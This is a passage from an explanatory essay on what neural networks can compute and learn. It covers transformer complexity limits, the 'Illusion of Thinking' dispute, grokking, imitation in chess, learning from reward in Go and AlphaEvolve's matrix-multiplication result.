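| One pass with a fixed number of bits cannot always tell which of two symbols is in the majority | Proved |
| One pass with logarithmic precision cannot track swaps of five balls | Follows if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| One pass with logarithmic precision cannot solve every problem in P | Follows if TC0 and P differ |
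| A polynomial number of written steps gives exactly P | Proved for idealised attention |
| n^1.01 written steps solve more than n do | Proved for idealised attention |

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even the question of whether TC0 equals P is open. If they are equal, one pass with enough blank tokens could do everything that a polynomial number of written steps can. Hardly anyone expects them to be equal, but the common statement that transformers "provably" need a chain of thought for such problems omits the assumption that they differ.

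### Weights with infinitely many digits

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent neural networks whose weights are rational numbers can simulate any Turing machine, and that networks whose weights can be any real number can compute things no Turing machine can. If the second result held for physical machines, the architecture of some networks would allow them to compute more than any digital computer can.

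Their mathematics is correct, and the extra power comes from the weights, as a simple case shows. Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. But there is a real number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits encode the answers, with a 1 in the nth place if program n stops and a 0 if it does not. A network with this number as a weight can read the digits one at a time. It doubles the number, and if the result is at least 1, the digit is 1 and the network subtracts 1. Otherwise the digit is 0. The network then repeats the process with the number that remains. Starting from 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, this gives 1, then 0, then 1.

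The logician Martin Davis replied, in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), that such networks produce uncomputable answers only because their weights already contain them. The network looks up the answer instead of solving the problem, so Samuel's slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in is almost literally true here.

Someone would also have to get the number into the network. Training on a digital computer cannot do this, because the computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit weight, for example, can take at most 65,536 values. Even if an analogue device could hold a real-valued weight, reading its thousandth binary digit would require keeping the weight steady to about one part in 10³⁰¹, and even slight noise would corrupt the reading long before the thousandth digit.

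Davis's objection therefore succeeds against any claim about networks that people can build and train, though the theorem still holds for ideal machines. Early proofs that transformers are as powerful as Turing machines also relied on infinite precision, which Kolaitis and Sengupta say many researchers consider unrealistic. The newer proofs avoid this by storing the intermediate steps in written tokens.

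### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so the limits on a single pass do not apply to them directly. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of these models' reasoning with four puzzles whose size could be varied. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15.

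Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger puzzles.

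Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that he credits largely to the language model Claude Opus. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and for 13 disks 82,000, but the Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000. A list for 15 disks would be about five times that limit. Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing, another of the puzzles, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. The Apple team had scored these unsolvable cases as failures by the models.

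The point about River Crossing is decisive for those cases. The point about output length is weaker, because Lawsen grants that most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the collapse came at seven or eight disks, and they leave out the cases above 12. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He cites an output in which a model explained that it was stopping to keep the answer short, but one such output does not establish that this caused most of the failures.

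Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. In a few trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the models could state the method, but weaker evidence that they could work it out, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing the program also does not test whether they can carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

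Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results partly support both sides. Models still had trouble at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but once the team removed the unsolvable cases of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave a language model the method, asked for one move per call, and took a vote among repeated calls.

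With suitable weights, the architecture could compute any one of these moves in a single pass. In the shortest solution, the move's number determines which disk moves. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its two final zeros mean that the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always travels around the pegs in the same direction. Counting and checking digits are well within TC0. Small errors that build up over a long answer better explain the early collapse. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.99% and never corrects a mistake, it has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens correctly. Lawsen presents this calculation but rejects the argument, because models can adapt to their own limitations. Meyerson and colleagues' system succeeded because it caught errors at every move.

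An experiment with the shell game shows how easily people can blame the architecture for a failure with another cause. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested models that accept video on clips of a ball hidden under one of three identical cups, which were then swapped five times. All the existing models they tested scored close to one in three, the rate for guessing. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is as hard as the five-ball task, and present this as a reason why models need written steps. But the proof does not cover three cups, and the models also failed with two cups. Some models wrote out the swaps step by step in logical order, but the swaps they described had not happened. Their main problem was seeing which cups moved. After Liu and Lee trained one model to write down where the objects were throughout the video,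 it scored over 90%.

### A limit on steps and memory

The same subject can fall within or beyond the limits that the theorems and puzzles show for transformers, depending on how it is presented. If each cup in the shell game has its own colour, a model only has to find the right colour in the last frame, and Liu and Lee place this version in AC0. Merrill and colleagues' proof about chess applies when the record gives only the squares a piece moves from and to. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the position easier to follow.

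The architecture limits how many steps a network can take one after another in a single pass, and how much it can store during that pass. Writing out intermediate steps eases both limits, but only up to the length of text the model can handle, for which Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens. A laptop also has finite memory, so it too falls short of a Turing machine. Some problems, such as determining for every program whether it will stop, cannot be solved by any computer, so that limit is not particular to neural networks.

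The designers of the transformer accepted few sequential steps because a network that handles all positions at once is much faster to train. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. More recent designs suggest some room for improvement. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) combines attention with a kind of recurrent layer, and with blank tokens such hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including the five-ball task. In the paper's experiments, the hybrid stayed nearly perfect at tracking as the number of updates grew, while a plain transformer's accuracy fell quickly.

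The word "limit" is therefore accurate when it refers to architecture, but the architecture restricts a network's makers as much as the network. They can choose how many layers it has and how many tokens it may write, but they can't use those choices to confine it to the tasks they had in mind, because an architecture with enough steps for one task has enough for countless others, including many that nobody has thought of.

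## What a network can learn from examples alone

A network's architecture can compute countless functions, and training selects one of them. The training examples narrow the choice but never fully determine it, because many functions give the same outputs on every example and differ on other inputs.

### Why data leave a gap

Suppose training on the symmetry task covers 60 of the 64 rows. Each of the remaining four could have the answer 0 or 1, so there are 16 ways to complete the table, all of which fit the training data perfectly. Any learner gets an average of two of the four rows right across those 16 tables, no better than tossing a coin.

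*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s. If every way of assigning answers to cases is equally likely, and there are k possible answers, then every learning method has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen cases, which is 50% for two answers and 90% for ten.

The theorem assumes that every assignment is equally likely, and almost all assignments have no pattern. One measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about are among the rare patterned ones, and that neural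 networks have built-in biases that suit such problems.

The one-weight model y = w·x illustrates such a preference. Its only example was x = 2 with the answer 6, so training set w to 3, and the model outputs 18 for x = 6. If the designer had chosen y = w·x² instead, training would have set w to 1.5. That model also outputs 6 for x = 2, but it outputs 54 for x = 6, and the data provides no reason to prefer 18 over 54.

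If the architecture allows both, as in y = v·x + u·x², the result depends on the training procedure. If training starts from v = 3 and u = 0, the error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the answer for x = 6 is 18. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent with small steps arrives at v = 0.6 and u = 1.2, and the answer is 46.8. The designers' choices therefore help determine the answer for x = 6, even if they never considered that input.

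### The slogan that networks only interpolate

Critics often say that neural networks "only interpolate", meaning that they can fill in between known cases but cannot go beyond them. This claim has an exact geometric version. An input made up of many numbers is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so a picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the triangle with those points as its corners. A new point lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. A network interpolates when it makes a prediction for a point inside the hull and extrapolates when the point is outside.

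By this definition the slogan is false. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new cases in more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. Keeping a new point inside the hull takes more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is around 51 for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. The theorem is exact only as d grows without bound, so these numbers are rough.

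Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues ran three standard image collections through a trained network and looked at the 512 numbers it produced for each picture. When they kept ten of those numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for the two collections of photographs.

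*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. In a ball with 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. Inputs made up only of on/off values are corners of a cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, so the 1986 family-tree network extrapolated on all four of its test facts.

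This does not show that networks can go far beyond their training data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the hull is useless as a test when there are more dimensions than examples, because almost every new point is then outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull to an extent that is "significant yet limited". Balestriero and colleagues conclude only that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do. People who use the slogan usually mean something looser, that networks succeed only on cases similar to those in training, which can't be tested until someone defines "similar".

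### Comparison with stored examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers a definition. A kernel machine is a method that keeps training examples and answers a new case by comparing it with each of them. Domingos proved that, as the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, the output of any trained model for a new input x can be written as

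y = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_mK(x, x_m) + b

Here b is the output before training, K(x, x₁) is the similarity between the new input and the first training example, and a₁ is the weight on that similarity. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the network's weights move their outputs in the same direction, with this effect summed over the whole of training.

In the one-weight model, the output changes by x for each unit of change in w, so the similarity between a new input x and the training input 2 is 2x, apart from a factor for the length of training, which can go into the coefficient. Training moved w from 1 to 3, so the final output 3x is the initial output x plus the similarity 2x, with a coefficient of 1. For x = 5, that is 5 + 10 = 15.

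Domingos wrote that kernel machines simply memorise the data, and that his result casts doubt on the common view that networks discover new ways of representing it. He also thought the result explained why networks can fail badly on inputs far from any training example.

But the one-weight model has exactly the form Domingos describes, and it triples 500 as accurately as it triples 2. A model that compares new inputs with stored examples can still work far from those examples, depending on how it measures similarity. Domingos points out that his measure can count all the peaks of a sine wave as close together, however far apart they are.

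The coefficients are also a problem. In an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed after training, but in Domingos's formula the coefficients and b depend on the new input, as he concedes in a remark after the proof. If the coefficients can change with every input, the formula rules out very little. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence difficult to interpret. They show that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, but the finished network is the sum of all these changes, and the measure of similarity shifts as the weights do.

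Courtois and colleagues still found the idea useful. They extended the theorem to steps of ordinary size, with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. In simple tasks, the similarities helped explain a network's predictions. In a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, their network failed on shapes too different from those in training, as Domingos would expect. The theorem is therefore a reasonable account of some failures, but it does not show that a trained network cannot follow a general rule.

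### A network that learned to add

The best-understood case of a network learning a general rule is addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 becomes 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 50 comes after 49.

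The network soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the unseen pairs wrong, so it had memorised its examples. Further training appeared to achieve nothing for a long time, but after around 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network turns each number into an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In the simplest version, adding 1 to a number increases its angle by 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. The number 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. Because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started, their sum of 477.9 degrees is the same as 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37.

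The network stores each angle θ as the pair cos θ and sin θ, and combines pairs with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle for c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two angles match.

With only one set of angles, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, so the network uses five sets, which multiply the basic step by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 with the multiplier 14, almost as much as the right answer, 37, but it scores −0.99 with the multiplier 35. If all five sets counted equally, 37 would have a total of 5 and 45 a total of about 1.4.

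Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but it performed slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the weights and trigonometric functions, because the account predicted the effect of each removal.

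The jump in accuracy was also less sudden than it looked. The network developed the rotation method gradually, while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. In this experiment, grokking did not happen without a penalty of this kind.

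A table of memorised answers and the rotation method fit the 3,800 training pairs equally well, so the data alone did not determine which one the network learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the leading explanation as a competition between the two under weight decay, which favours the method that needs smaller weights. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the rotation method needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. The explanation correctly predicted that a network which had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples.

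The data did not determine which method a network learned either. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), networks trained on modular addition may use the "Clock" method, which resembles the one above, or a different one called "Pizza". Both arrange the numbers in circles and give the right answers.

Under the geometric definition, the network extrapolated on every unseen pair, because its inputs are corners of a cube. In another sense it did not extrapolate, because the unseen pairs only recombined the 113 numbers already available to it. It has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so it cannot add them.

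### Outplaying the players it imitates

In modular addition, the training answers were all correct, but examples from people include mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a network trained to imitate people can do better than they do. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on records of games from the website Lichess between players below a chosen rating. Training rewarded the networks for predicting the next character of the record, not for winning. Nobody gave them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

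The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500, but only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature. This setting controls how strongly the choice of move is weighted towards the most probable one. Suppose a network gives a good move a probability of 60% and a blunder 40%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the blunder four times in ten. At 0.1, each probability is raised to the tenth power and rescaled, so the good move has a probability of 98%. The strongest results came at 0.001, where the network almost always plays its most probable move.

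A network can outperform the experts it learned from because, at a low temperature, it follows their most common choice, much like a majority vote. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%, so a majority is right 68% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the network instead acts like someone who copies a randomly chosen judge and is right only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a network cannot beat the best of its experts if the experts contribute equally on every input.

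Voting helps only if the judges are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistakes. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as each judge. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The chess results are consistent with this. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and think this is the likely reason, though they could measure variety only in positions that came up often. They also found that a low temperature helped a lot in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at different moments.

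These networks became more skilled than the people who supplied their data. However, Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Most of the good moves were already in the games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways to surpass the sources. In skill selection, a model follows different experts on the subjects each knows best. In skill generalisation, it does something that none of them could do. The paper's experiments with simulated experts suggest that surpassing the sources in these ways depends on several kinds of diversity in the data.

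### Rare tasks and rare answers

If training data shape what a network learns, its failures should reflect what was common or rare in the data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this for language models because their training rewards probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where the probability of the text should make no difference.

One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though neither is harder. GPT-4 decoded one sentence about plans correctly when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, its output was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely sentence, decoding 51% of messages correctly, compared with 13% when the answer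 was an unlikely string of words.

Arithmetic showed the same pattern. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. That calculation is common online because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

Later models did much better. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, reported large gains on rare tasks. Probability still affected o1's performance, but less than it had affected earlier models. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Even where its accuracy was nearly perfect, it sometimes wrote far more hidden steps for the rare version of a task. For example, it used more steps to form an acronym from the second letter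 of each word than from the first.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that rare words still lower models' accuracy in some tests of grammar, but not all. It tested whether seven models preferred a grammatical sentence to a faulty one, with common or rare words in the same construction. On one kind of passive sentence, average accuracy fell from 80% with common words to 66% with the rarest. On sentences about causing something to happen, it stayed at 74%. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of comparing probabilities, accuracy on those sentences fell too, from 93% to 84%, so the result depends partly on the method of testing.

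*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five leading models on programming problems in five obscure languages. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many projects as each of these languages. Any program can in principle be written in them, so the main difference from Python was how familiar the models were with them. The models' main difficulty in the rarest languages was writing valid code, while in the less rare ones it was turning a solution into code that did the right thing.

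An obscure language may also be awkward to use, so such tests cannot fully separate rarity from difficulty. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) dealt with this by adding examples of an unusual task to ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. The researchers trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and the larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. Whether a task is too rare to learn therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on the data.

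### Combining familiar steps

A task can also be new because it combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Long multiplication is a good test because it needs only single-digit products, sums and carrying. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step.

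Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of familiar calculations instead of learning the procedure. Part of their evidence was that the models' wrong answers often contained some correct digits. The last digit of 347 × 286 must be 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, and a model can learn that shortcut without learning to multiply.

They also kept training well after accuracy on familiar sizes stopped rising, in case grokking occurred, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve. This is weak evidence that grokking would never occur. Their longest run went through the data about 60 times and cost $50,000, while the much smaller modular addition network needed around 10,000 passes. The tests also differed, because the modular addition test did not require longer calculations than those in training.

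By 2025, models that wrote out long reasoning did better at multiplication, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Without such reasoning, models still did very poorly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most made a noticeable number of errors when adding 20-digit numbers. The exception was a version of Gemini that could run program code, which gets around the weakness without removing it from the network.

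The errors follow patterns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to several small language models that had not been further trained as chatbots. When small models of the Qwen family got one of the lower digits wrong, the digit they gave was usually still correctly odd or even. Wrong higher digits were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. Bolton and colleagues infer that the models track several repeating patterns in numbers, and track odd and even more reliably than the exact digit. That would be loosely similar to the rotation method, though errors alone cannot establish what happens inside the models.

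Varied training data helps a network handle new combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some combinations of properties, such as colour and shape, and tested them on others. With the same number of training images, a wider range of combinations helped more than extra examples of each one. Similarly, in modular addition, training on under a third of the pairs was enough for a network to solve the rest.

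Tasks that need a new kind of step are harder. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used scores on models' answers to train them in basic operations on one-dimensional data. The researchers then tested the models on structures that organise points in two dimensions, which require operations missing from the training. The basic skills helped little there, and the models made only modest gains on familiar problems written in everyday language.

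## Learning from feedback, and results the designers could not produce

The networks in the previous section learned from answers that people had supplied. A network that imitates weak chess players can outplay them, but most of its good moves were already in their games. Reinforcement learning, or learning from a score, requires only a way to judge the network's answers, not examples of good ones, and people can often judge answers they could not have found.

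### Try, check, reinforce

Suppose a network must choose between answers A and B, and a single weight w sets the probability of choosing A to p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). In imitation learning, a teacher shows the network that A is right, and training raises w by the learning rate times (1 − p).

With a score, nobody shows the network anything. It picks an answer at random, according to its current probabilities. A checker returns a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. If the network picked A, training then applies

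new w = old w + learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

With a learning rate of 1 and a starting probability of 10%, the first rewarded try raises p to 21%, the second to 37% and the third to 53%. In this simplest version, trying B earns no reward and leaves w unchanged. Most real systems also make answers with below-average scores less likely.

The rewarded step is the same size as the imitation step, but the network first had to produce A by itself. If the probability of producing A is 10%, that takes ten tries on average, and if it is one in a million, it takes a million. If the probability is exactly zero, it never happens, so there is nothing to reinforce. In exchange, nobody has to know the answer beforehand.

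### Self-play in Go

Samuel's checkers program already adjusted its weights based on the results of games, but Samuel had chosen the factors it measured. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which skipped that stage. It started with the rules and random weights, and learned by playing against itself.

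For each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A search then tries out 1,600 continuations, mostly through moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. Because it looks ahead, the search usually picks better moves than the network's raw probabilities would. Once the game is over, training pushes down

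(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result, 1 or −1, and each π is the share of the search that went to one move. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, the second term pulls the 10% upwards. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates its own play after a search has improved it. The better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

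After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within 24 hours of training. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals did not use. It learned ladders, a simple chasing pattern that beginners meet early, surprisingly late.

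Nobody on the team could play Go at anything like this level, so a machine can far exceed its makers' skill. The team did supply the rules, the scoring, the search method and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is the same problem.

Self-play also leaves gaps, because learning from the score produces great skill in the positions that self-play reaches but doesn't guarantee skill in others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program built on the same principles. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor Go player. It set up ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudged, and a strong human player could learn to win the same way. Strong opponents rarely build such positions, so KataGo had little experience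 of them.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

DeepMind extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero. AlphaZero was so strong that it might have learned ideas people lacked, rather than just calculating further ahead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched it for such ideas and published their work in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*.

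They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a best line of play and some inferior ones. The team looked for a direction that involved as few neurons as possible and along which the activations in the best line scored higher than those in an inferior line. This method produced many candidates, most of them useless, so they applied two filters.

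The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught and whether it was new. To test whether it could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they compared the directions needed to describe activations from human games with those needed for AlphaZero's own games, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

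Four top grandmasters then worked through some puzzles without help, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words. All four did better on the last set than on the first, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each set was small, so the lowest gain amounts to roughly one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle. The evidence from the weaker network is firmer because the team could compare it with a network trained on other positions. If even part of the grandmasters' gain came from AlphaZero's lines, training on a score produced knowledge of chess that some of the world's best players lacked and could use.

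### Whether feedback adds ability to language models

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text before it receives any score, so the score may only bring out what the model could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models, which have not had this kind of training, with versions rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The rewarded versions solved more problems when given one try at each. When the models had tens or hundreds of tries, and a problem counted as solved if any try succeeded, the base models caught up and often solved more. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

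If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its tries are independent, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. The invented numbers below show how training can raise a model's success rate on a single try and still leave it unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

| | Base model | After training |
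|---|---|---|
| Chance per try on an easier problem | 30% | 90% |
| Chance per try on a harder problem | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average solved with 1 try | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average solved with 256 tries | 96% | 51% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once. It has also concentrated the model's attempts on approaches that usually earn a reward, and the rare approach that solved the harder problem has nearly disappeared. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make the base model's existing solutions more likely. But learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems solved.

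More tries also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so luck does not explain all of the correct answers. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On AIME problems, the trained model then kept its lead even with many tries. A language model judged the reasoning, which weakens the result somewhat.

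Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The starting model failed some of the puzzles on every try, while the trained model was nearly perfect on them. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, training reduced the number of problems the model solved when given many tries, as Yue and colleagues had found.

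Experiments with invented tasks give clearer evidence, because the answers could not have been in the training text. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. They taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model then did better on chains longer than those it had trained on. Rewarding it for single functions did not have this effect, nor did training it to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems.

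Getting the first success remains the hard part. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, worked with families of programming problems that their starting model never solved. They began by giving partial credit for passing some of the tests. The model then produced almost no full solutions for a long stretch of training before its success rate rose sharply. Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found in controlled experiments that rewards extended a model's abilities when the tasks were slightly too hard for it. The model learned little from tasks it had already mastered or tasks far beyond its abilities.

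So the original finding holds for many training runs, but not for all learning from scores. A nonzero chance of success doesn't prove that an ability was already there. A Go player that picks moves at random has some chance of playing a perfect game, but with at least 150 options for each of 100 moves, the chance of any particular sequence is below one in 10²¹⁷. AlphaGo Zero began as roughly that player, and nobody would say that training merely brought out a skill it already had.

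### Discoveries in mathematics, and how people checked them

Mathematics gives the clearest examples of results nobody had before, because a proof can be checked without knowing how it was found. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers (matrices) the standard way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had found a method with fewer that used ordinary or complex numbers and also worked when the entries were themselves matrices. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one that takes 48, using complex numbers. Anyone can confirm it by expanding the formulas and comparing 4,096 coefficients.

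AlphaEvolve learns from a score without changing the weights of its language models. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the highest-scoring programs go back to the models as material for further changes.

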